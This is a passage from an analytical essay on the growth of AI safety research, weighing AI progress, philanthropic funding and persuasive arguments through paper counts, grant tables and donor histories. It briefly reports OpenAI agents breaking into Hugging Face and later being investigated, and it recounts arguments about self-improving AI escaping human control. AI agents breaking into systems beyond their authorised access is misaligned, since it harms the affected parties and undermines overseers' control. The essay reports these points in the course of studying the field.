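| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | – | 9 | 2 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | 14 | 4 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | 10 | 7 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | – | 15 | 11 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | – | 5 (to September) | 2 (to September) | 744 | 6.1% |
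| 2026 | – | – | – | 999 (two conferences) | 8.3% |

Technical organisations began to multiply first. The list has 11 technical entries from the five years 2016 to 2020 and 23 from 2021 and 2022 alone. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, too late to explain those 23. Founders started 25 more in 2023 and 2024, so there was no obvious jump after its release either. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and the growth of safety grants in 2021 and 2022 are better candidates.

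The founding dates of policy and advocacy groups fit the release of ChatGPT much better. The list has six new groups from 2021 and 2022 and 18 from 2023 and 2024. Some of the later ones are government bodies, including the British and American safety institutes and the European AI Office. At least one is not really new, since the 2024 entry for MIRI marks the existing institute's turn to advocacy.

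These tallies are biased toward groups that survived. The compiler was searching in 2025 and could easily have missed a small group that opened in 2017 and closed in 2019. Only three of the 70 technical entries had closed. The low counts for the early years may therefore be partly due to missing groups, though the compiler would have to have missed many of them for the rise in 2021 to disappear.

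Growth in papers picked up about three years after growth in organisations. The safety share of papers rose from 0.7% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2023, then nearly tripled in a year. Silva's series also turns most sharply between 2023 and 2024.

Safety organisations were too small to have written most of the papers, though they may have contributed to them by training people and setting an agenda that others took up. Their staff grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025 while safety papers grew 15.5-fold, and only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. Most of the new papers came from people in universities and companies who already had jobs and changed what they worked on. Papers could probably increase more abruptly than staff numbers because a professor can quickly switch a doctoral student to a new topic, while a new institute needs money,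 an office and people to hire.

### Why 2024 and not 2023

If ChatGPT caused the rise in papers, the rise should have come after a delay. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn for a conference the following spring, ICML around January for July, and NeurIPS in May for December. Authors had therefore submitted their ICLR 2023 papers two months before ChatGPT came out, and had only weeks to react before the ICML 2023 deadline. The share jumped in 2024, the first year in which authors at all three conferences could have planned and written a paper after seeing ChatGPT.

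The timing fits well, but a slower rise had already begun. The increase to 1.0% in 2022 can't be due to ChatGPT, because the last of those conferences closed submissions that spring. From 2021 to 2023 the share grew by about half each year. At that rate it would have reached a little over 5% in 2026, but it reached 8.3%. On that reading, whatever happened in 2023 pushed the share well above its earlier trend. That trend rests on very few papers, though. The rise from 2021 to 2022 is a difference of only 17 papers, and a model could have produced most of it by misclassifying a dozen abstracts.

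The model that the compiler fitted in 2022 projected 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The 2025 list had about 620, or 28% more, but some of the excess arose because the compiler had found more organisations.

### Did researchers change their work or only their words?

A classifier that reads abstracts can't tell a new line of research from an old one relabeled as safety. If safety became fashionable in 2023, some authors would have described work they were doing anyway as safety. Silva's study guards against this by dropping papers that mention safety only in passing, which removed about 31% of the candidates. But it would still count a paper whose author sincerely described it as safety research, even if they would have done the same experiments in 2019 as robustness research.

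Some of the growth comes from the definitions. Under Silva's rules, attacking a language model to find its weaknesses counts as safety research, but attacking a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research. Between 2022 and 2025, much of machine learning moved to language models. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five conferences. They found fewer than 340 papers a year on language models up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. A researcher who spent the whole period looking for inputs that fool a model could have been counted under reliability at first and under safety later, just because they switched models.

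The rule can't have produced the whole rise. Silva's study has 549 papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) and on robustness to such attacks, about a quarter of all its safety papers. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025 and none deserved the label, removing them would lower that year's safety share from 6.4% to 3.6%, still more than twice the 2023 share with no papers removed. The calculation doesn't cover papers on training chatbots to behave as their makers wish, which also count as safety and which companies would want for commercial reasons.

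Safety papers also grew faster than language-model papers from 2023 to 2025, increasing seven- or eightfold in both classifications while language-model papers increased about fourfold. The growth of language-model research therefore does not fully explain the growth of safety research. Still, language models must have contributed a lot, and this complicates the capability explanation. That explanation usually holds that better AI made people worry, but better AI also gave them something to study. Nobody could test chatbots for deception until chatbots could hold a conversation, and a researcher may run such a test because it is publishable, without worrying about catastrophe.

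### What the dates can rule out

Timing is most useful as evidence against a claim. It rules out ChatGPT as the reason technical organisations began to multiply, and makes it unlikely that their own staff wrote most of the later papers.

The figures also count against the idea that any AI milestone is enough to make the field grow. In 2019, three years after the Go victory, only nine of 2,701 papers at the three conferences were about safety in the narrow sense. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the share was the same in 2021. Broader counts started rising in 2015 for Juric and colleagues and in 2016 for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. A rise that began in 2015 can't be a response to a Go match in 2016, and Juric and colleagues attributed the strongest growth, in topics such as interpretability and robustness, mainly to near-term uses of AI in areas such as medicine and transport. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh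 ran their final search on 1 November 2023, too early to include most of the papers written after ChatGPT.

The capability explanation could still hold if different people noticed different milestones. Those who founded organisations in 2021 and 2022 were already watching AI closely, and GPT-3 may have been enough to prompt them. Most machine learning researchers had not been thinking about safety, and only a product that their relatives were using got their attention. This is plausible, and it would explain why the number of organisations grew before the number of papers. It would also make ideas part of the explanation, because some people treated GPT-3 as a warning as a result of having already read the arguments.

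In Silva's figures, AI ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of those accepted from 2020 to 2025, while safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of worry about AI, including bias and privacy, yet only safety gained a larger share. Perhaps ethics had already reached its natural size by 2020, or perhaps the new models made loss of control seem more pressing than discrimination. The contrast is also consistent with safety having something that ethics lacked, such as a ready-made set of research problems or richer donors.

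The sudden jump in AI safety papers does not by itself show what caused it, because other AI topics have grown in the same way. Khanbayov and Kurban found that several topics stayed marginal for years and then surged across conferences within one to three years, while others, such as reinforcement learning, grew smoothly. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025. That 16-fold rise is almost the same as the 15.5-fold rise in safety papers over the same three years, and no movement was urging people to study diffusion models. Khanbayov and Kurban decline to draw causal conclusions about the growth in papers, but their results show that AI researchers can move to a topic in large numbers without a campaign.

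The weakest way to use timing is to start from a jump and look backwards for its cause, because several causes may fit. Between 2020 and 2023 there were at least three celebrated model releases, several large new sources of money and then a wave of public statements about extinction. The 2024 jump in papers is better evidence for the effect of ChatGPT, because it came when a response was due, given conference schedules. But a doctoral student who received a grant in 2022 would also have published a paper in about 2024.

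## What grant records show

Grant records can test the money explanation more directly than dates can, because they show who gave money, how much they gave and what it paid for.

### Spending by year

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post, is the best source for the early years. It adds up grants from public databases, and its totals were last revised in January 2025. It counts research on risks from very advanced AI, including existential risk, but not work on bias, privacy or jobs. For 2024 onwards, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has published its own totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of the recent figures for other funders come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many are best guesses. Manifund runs a website where donors fund safety projects in public, and it appears in its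 own table.

| Year | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Other funders on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | none | – |
| 2015 | $1.2M | Elon Musk, $10M |
| 2016 | $6.6M | – |
| 2017 | $43.2M | – |
| 2018 | $4.3M | – |
| 2019 | $63.8M | – |
| 2020 | $19.6M | – |
| 2021 | $90.8M | Two cryptocurrency donors to MIRI, $19.6M |
| 2022 | $118.7M | FTX Future Fund, about $32M |
| 2023 | $46M | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $30M; Long-Term Future Fund, $4.3M |
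| 2024 | $168M | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $41M |
| 2025 | $351M | Longview, $60M; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $35M; Macroscopic, $30M; others, about $32M |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1B | OpenAI Foundation, $250M; Longview, $200M; Macroscopic, $100M; Astralis, $100M; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $64M; others, about $138M |

A reader copied the first column's figures for 2014 to 2022 from the yearly sums behind an early version of the overview's chart, but didn't label them. They look like Open Philanthropy's grants alone, since $1.2 million for 2015 can't include Musk's $10 million. They add up to more than the roughly $336 million the overview later gave as Open Philanthropy's total for all years, so the figures for single years are only a rough guide.

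The early sums also fluctuate because foundations often record several years of funding in a single year. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to cover five years. This may explain why the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million, while the table lists $43 million from one funder.

Some of the jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 comes from a change of definition, because the 2024 figure is Coefficient's own total, which includes security and field-building. An unsigned wiki entry, Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, puts the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, which would mean almost no growth that year. The entry is weak evidence, but it shows how much the growth estimate depends on what counts as AI safety spending. The doubling in 2025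 and the near-tripling in 2026 are more reliable, because the totals for 2024 through 2026 all come from Coefficient.

Most of this money came too late to explain the field's growth up to 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as the table shows for the whole decade to 2023. By 2022 the field had grown to about 400 full-time workers with much less funding.

The largest funder's grants fell after 2022. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that effective altruist grantmaking as a whole also gradually declined from that year, though its compiler warned that later data changed some of the conclusions. Founders still kept starting new organisations in 2023 and 2024. This seems to count against the money explanation, though only weakly, because multi-year grants from 2021 and 2022 could have supported existing groups through the dip and some of the new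 organisations were government institutes.

### What the totals leave out

The overview had to guess at company spending by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by the median salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and equipment. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, this came to $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The writer thought the estimate was too low, because companies probably spend far more on computing than the charities whose tax returns supplied the multiplier. The estimate is also old, since it puts Anthropic's total staff at 164.

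The companies' joint grants are easier to trace and are small. Four of the companies set up a shared fund of about $10 million in October 2023, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. The fund was winding down by late 2026.

The overview's best guess for universities was about $1 million in a normal year, but its estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether it counted only academics close to EA. The US National Science Foundation added $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce, well over twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year.

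Even the philanthropic records are incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database omitted a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety. The overview left out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which is more than the table shows from the largest funder up to 2023. The institute has passed on little of that gift as grants to others, judging by its published grants for 2025, which total $7.08 million. Announcements can also overstate funding. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund could find no sign that the money had materialised.

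In August, Manifund (2026) launched Trace, a database meant to combine these records. By November it tracked $3.5 billion. AI assigned most of the cause labels, and the data for funders that publish nothing are guesses, so Trace is better for finding grants than for adding them up.

### How concentrated the money was

According to Manifund, Coefficient supplied $409 million of about $566 million in 2025, or 72%. The $409 million comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million instead gives a share of 69%. Manifund expects Coefficient to supply about $1 billion of $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54%. These totals count some grants twice because Coefficient funds organisations that make grants themselves.

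Funding sources have diversified less than the smaller share in 2026 suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was for years the main alternative to Open Philanthropy, and it gave away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of its 2025 round went to AI. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the main round. The fund's own advisers still choose the grants, so an applicant whom Coefficient turned down can get a second opinion there, but the money increasingly comes from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient.

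Coefficient has also been attracting donors other than Cari Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), the university's centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, including over $200 million from these other donors.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new funder. Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

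Much more money could come from shares in AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion across all causes. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking funds, expects billions of it to reach AI safety and warns that the field has too few grantmakers to spend it well. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, a critical account, expects the new donors to rely on a few advisers such as Coefficient and Longview. If so, the number of donors could grow a lot while the number of people choosing grants barely changes.

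Money of this kind would also make the three explanations harder to separate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized, so a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for that scrutiny. Conversely, more capable AI raises the value of the shares that fund safety work.

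*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (July 2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had so far brought in little money from new donors. ChatGPT seems to have increased funding mainly by prompting existing donors to give more.

### What the grants bought

Research organisations got the largest grants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's renewal in 2026 was $68 million over three years. Coefficient also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on safety. Coefficient approved the institute's grant 12 days after the first conversation.

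Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, received $36.6 million in November 2025 and a two-year grant of more than $70 million in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. Philanthropy had paid for part of the expertise behind the investigation, which TNW called the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading laboratory's worst incident.

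Policy groups draw on a wider range of donors. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from the large AI companies, has funded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. An adviser to one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds wrote that many think tanks outside the United States prefer not to take money from an American foundation, for fear of seeming to be influenced by it. Older foundations have barely entered the field. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for international meetings of scientists.

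Training is cheaper. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces a 2025 grant record of about $1.04 million for ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. The overview estimated that the MATS fellowship cost less than $1 million in summer 2023. It accepted about 60 of 460 applicants, so each place cost less than about $17,000. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, began making grants at scale in 2026, after Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. By November it had made 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller grants averaging about $3,000.

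There is little evidence on what became of the trainees. According to Longterm Wiki, 78% of MATS alumni work on alignment. This figure doesn't show how much the programme contributed, because applicants were already interested in alignment and the programme chose the strongest 13% of them. A fair test would compare the last few people it accepted with the first few it rejected.

### Who paid for the papers

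Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, which provides a check that doesn't depend on donors' records. The forum project on conference papers also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

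Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, only about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund came next among philanthropic funders with 10, so funding looks as concentrated in the papers as in the grant records. About 600 papers, or 26%, had a verified tie to at least one organisation or funder on the list, and many of those ties were to companies. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

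In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had a tie, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, but across all years before 2026, about 450 of roughly 1,350 papers had a tie, or a third. The share therefore seems to have halved. Papers with a tie made up only 145 of the 945-paper increase in yearly output from 2019 to 2026.

The project's count is a lower bound. Its list of organisations was selective, and the project covered only each paper's first page and the start of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. Its makers think they missed about 10% of the ties to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to 17 or 18%. The choice of conferences matters more, because many safety researchers publish in workshops or on forums, where people from the funded organisations are probably more common.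 BlueDot paid for the project, but the finding that most papers came from outside the funded groups does little to make a funder look good.

These numbers are evidence against the money explanation for the growth in papers. Most of that growth came from researchers who had no funding from safety donors and did not work for safety organisations, as the capability explanation predicts.

Defenders of the money explanation can reply that the early grants were seed money. On this reading, a small funded group worked out the problems and methods, and many more professors and students then took them up at their universities' expense. An author who spent the summer of 2022 in a funded fellowship and now has a university post might thank no funder in a 2026 paper. The falling share would then be a sign of success, because the field would have become an ordinary part of science that no longer depends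 on its first donors.

Acknowledgements aren't enough to choose between these readings, but citations could help. If donors seeded the growth, papers without a tie to them should build on earlier papers that had one. The project's makers list citation analysis as future work. The test would have to separate the influence of early work funded by donors from that of early work by companies, because the overview credits OpenAI with inventing RLHF, the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and Anthropic with major work on interpretability. Chatbot makers had commercial reasons to develop RLHF anyway.

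### Would the work have happened anyway?

Grant records don't show what would have happened without the grants. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the infrastructure Redwood represents "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right about the organisation, since its work is a public good that no customer would buy. But its researchers could have worked on safety at a company or a university, where they would have been less independent but might still have produced some of the same research.

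Funders' own success stories are weaker evidence. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund recalls giving $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that later merged into Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. The small grant may well have been decisive, but Manifund told the story while raising money and said it was picking out a few successes. Judging such grants would also require knowing what happened to the groups Manifund turned down.

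Each donor becomes easier to replace as the number of donors grows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one research centre, and if one had refused, the others might have covered part of the gap. A dominant donor's refusal matters more. The adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that organisations in areas that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had stopped funding could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and had to meet a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times higher. This estimate supports the view that money limited what people could do, though it doesn't show how many of these groups closed or shrank.

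A 2026 grant round offers a better test. Its organisers received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects, according to Manifund. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. If most of these disappear, the money explanation gains some support, but if most go ahead anyway, grants of this size matter less than funders suppose.

Large grants can increase the number of safety organisations without increasing the number of safety researchers. Coefficient says it tries to create organisations it thinks should exist, and in September 2026 it opened a call for founders, with potentially $200 million or more for the largest projects. It hopes that staff at the leading AI companies will apply, but anyone who leaves a company's safety team to found an institute was already working on safety.

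## Whether donors were persuaded before they paid

Grant records show who paid for AI safety work, but not why. Defenders of the ideas explanation say that arguments had already convinced the main donors when they gave. Set out in steps, the case runs:

1. The main donors believed that advanced AI might be catastrophic before they gave money to prevent it.
2. They believed it because of arguments they had read or heard.
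3. They would not have given the money without the belief.
4. So the arguments came before the money and helped to cause it.

Some people go further and infer that the arguments would have built the field without the donors. That inference also assumes that people convinced by the arguments would have worked unpaid or found other employers.

Some donors left dated documents, so we can check fairly easily whether they believed before they paid. Why they believed is harder to establish, since a person can be persuaded by an argument, by seeing someone he trusts accept it, or by progress in AI, and often can't tell which of these changed his mind.

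### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is the donor who best fits the argument that donors were persuaded before they paid. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he had sold his shares in Skype and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he came across an essay by Yudkowsky predicting that superhuman machines would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky, talked with him for four hours in a café in California, and gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR that relays a Wall Street Journal article, dates his discovery of Yudkowsky to 2008, but this doesn't change the order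 of events.

Tallinn was convinced by the argument about recursive self-improvement. A machine that is good enough at programming could improve itself, the improved version could do so again, and people might soon be unable to switch it off. In a 2018 interview that Effective Altruism published, Tallinn traced the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and said he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He also said that he checks an argument for bugs, as he would a program, and gives the claim some probability if he can't find one. Progress in AI is not part of this account, and there was little to alarm anyone in 2007, four years before IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

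Tallinn told these stories about a decade later, but his phone call and emails with Karnofsky were published in 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In them, Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

His belief does not explain how much he gave. *Popular Science* reported that by 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to the institute and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He had also given close to $200,000 to start the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. These three, among the 11 organisations he supported, received about $1.1 million in total. According to ERR, his published list of gifts to AI safety came to about $170 million by September 2026.

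His belief had not changed, so something else must explain why he gave more. In 2018 he said he had begun to increase his giving the year before, because money might mean nothing once AI reached human level. He also had much more to give. In 2021 he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, then worth $461 million, and the company's expected stock market listing could bring him billions. The argument seems to have persuaded him to start donating, and the approach of powerful AI and his growing wealth seem to have led him to donate much more.

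Jaan Tallinn's views on AI came before his stakes in AI companies, so the stakes did not produce them. He says he got to know Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, in about 2011, and he backed DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had invested to "displace money that doesn't care", a plan he now thinks failed. AI progress has since added to his concern. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu that improvements in AI keep making the old arguments "more strong and salient".

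### Elon Musk

The usual story about Musk is that he read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Fortune (2020) supports part of it, reporting that Bostrom's views influenced Musk and that Musk also funded Bostrom's centre at Oxford.

But Musk's fears may be older than *Superintelligence*. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a book on Hassabis, dates Musk's terror of existential risk to 2012, when Musk and Hassabis first met. If he is right, *Superintelligence* can't have started the fear, though it may have strengthened it or prompted the gift.

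When Musk met Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Hassabis might have given him an argument, or Musk might have been struck by how seriously an expert took the danger or by how fast DeepMind expected to progress. Hassabis knew the safety argument, since Mallaby says he met his co-founder Shane Legg at a safety lecture. Musk may therefore have learned of the danger from people who were building the technology.

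Rivalry also makes his motives harder to read. Mallaby says the early talks between Musk and Sam Altman about founding OpenAI in 2015 were all about being safer than DeepMind, and calls the result "a competitive safety thing". This rivalry is more relevant to OpenAI than to the gift to the Future of Life Institute, which paid for outside research and gave Musk no laboratory of his own.

Both accounts are second-hand, and Mallaby's came more than a decade after the meeting. In both, Musk was worried before he gave the $10 million, but neither establishes whether a book, a person or his view of AI's progress caused the worry.

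### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy and so helped decide where Moskovitz and Tuna's money went. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He is the most useful case because he rejected the argument for years and wrote down why.

He first heard it in 2007. Three years later, GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he replied that he knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to the institute's president.

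In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute's work by phone with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who was then working with GiveWell. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought people knew too little about the bomb to help and should spend their energy elsewhere.

Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky mainly objected that a very intelligent program need not act on the world at all. It could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. A user would describe a possible action, and the program would predict the result and print it. Tallinn replied that someone could easily connect such a program to another that carried out its advice, and that its makers would be tempted to let it rewrite its own code.

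Karnofsky doubted that a program could teach itself general intelligence by trial and error, because it would need a perfect simulation of the world to practise in. He pointed out that people had written most superhuman programs themselves, including chess programs. By late June, Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as at least 99% confidence that the first general AI would be a harmless adviser. Tallinn put the probability below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought it even more likely that narrower AI tools would make the institute's work obsolete first.

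An early donor had argued the case directly to a future grantmaker, at length and in good faith, but neither man had persuaded the other. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, which raised the Google Maps objection and also criticized the institute's lack of impressive achievements and supporters.

Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk by early 2015. He summarised the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and described it in detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had never found the basic argument for worrying about it absurd, but he held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He took this as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

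Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues weren't interested in the question or were afraid of looking unserious, and they didn't seem to have a rebuttal. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation. *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message was so close to the institute's, but it got a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of them used his Google Maps objection. The conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 settled the matter for him.

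So he changed his mind about a danger he had known of for more than seven years, mainly because of how other people had reacted to it. That can be a reasonable thing to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2012 he thought it 80% likely that experts had a strong rebuttal. Suppose also that if a rebuttal existed, there was only a 10% chance that nobody would produce it after a famous book on the subject, and that if none existed, there was a 90% chance of seeing none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

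(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The critics' silence would lower his confidence that a hidden rebuttal existed from 80% to 31%, even though he had heard no new argument for the danger.

Karnofsky seems to have needed the argument to change his mind, but it plainly wasn't enough on its own. He had judged that *Superintelligence* made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully, and the institute's version had not persuaded him. Defenders of the ideas explanation can say that people accepted the argument because it withstood a test, but that test depended on other people's reputations.

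AI progress was a lesser factor in his account. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successes. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to produce programs that act rather than advise, and both methods produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. That weakened his picture of a safe adviser, and his remark that people write the successful programs themselves also began to look dated. During 2015 he also came to expect very powerful AI sooner. He followed these technical trends through friends in the field, and no public milestone started them. The Go match took place in March 2016, about a year after he had changed his mind.

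Karnofsky also considered whether his friends had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's centre, and had come to think better of effective altruists in general. He called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one", but he is not the best judge of its influence on him. The Standard reports that he also once shared a home with Dario Amodei and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. But Dario Amodei was also a sceptic in 2011, so knowing him did not at first push Karnofsky towards worrying about AI.

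Karnofsky was also persuaded before he paid, though only by months. In 2015 Open Philanthropy looked closely at the research competition that the Future of Life Institute was running with Musk's money, and decided to add its own. Karnofsky had feared that Musk's gift and the new publicity meant the subject no longer needed him. In 2016 he argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist, and much larger grants followed.

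### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna gave far more than Tallinn or Musk, and the argument that donors were persuaded before they gave fits them worst. Their philanthropy was looking for causes before anyone there had settled on AI. In September 2011, GiveWell announced the project that became Open Philanthropy, to look beyond the proven charities it usually recommended. From 2013 to 2015, the project's staff compared causes by how important, neglected and solvable they were. Their choices included AI risk, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness.

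The documented reason for the couple's AI grants is therefore that they trusted their advisers. Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues had designed their process so that key individuals, including himself, "carry major weight" in choosing causes and grants. For years, Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, reportedly approved almost everything that Open Philanthropy recommended. It later declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre work on AI policy, so the couple did have their own opinions. Trust in Karnofsky would have been enough for them to make the AI grants, though they may also have found his case for AI risk convincing.

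Karnofsky was an adviser with very little money of his own, but if he had stayed a sceptic, most of this money would probably have gone to pandemics, animals or some other cause. So the idea he accepted helped determine which cause got the money, a question that resource mobilisation theory leaves open.

### How early money helped to persuade later donors

Tallinn, Musk and Karnofsky all worried about AI before they donated, and nobody had paid them to worry, so money did not create their belief. But small sums from earlier donors helped bring the arguments to later donors.

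The forum post *SIAI*, which goes through the Singularity Institute's official filings, records that the institute paid Yudkowsky for AI-related work in 2002, 2003 and 2004. Its donors were therefore supporting the writer who would convince Tallinn a few years later. The institute also spent about $101,600 on the 2007 Singularity Summit, a public conference. Tallinn spoke at a later summit and valued the event as a place to spread the ideas. Karnofsky attended in 2011 but was not convinced, and he published his critique the next year, so paying for an event did not guarantee that it would persuade people. But the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, ran the Puerto Rico conference, which did affect Karnofsky.

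Tallinn lent the arguments his reputation as well as his money. He said in 2018 that people needed to see a "brand" attached to an argument before they would take it seriously. His example was the philosopher Huw Price, his co-founder at the Cambridge centre, who had heard the arguments many times but by his own account took them seriously only when someone known for practical work in software did. The centre's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which Tallinn told *Popular Science* were "gateway drugs" that might lead people on to AI.

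Except at the very beginning, neither ideas nor money clearly came first in the years up to 2015. In the 2011 phone call, Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing. If he was right, a lack of money did not hold it back that year, although he also thought more could speed up the search for answers.

It doesn't follow that the field would have grown without its donors. After his conversion, Karnofsky wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is support communities that share his values and help them grow. Open Philanthropy became interested in grants to enlarge the effective altruism movement, with Beckstead in charge. Karnofsky had been persuaded by an idea, and he then paid to spread it and others like it. He evidently thought the ideas would spread better with money, although a grantmaker is likely to believe that grants matter.

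### Rich people whom nobody persuaded

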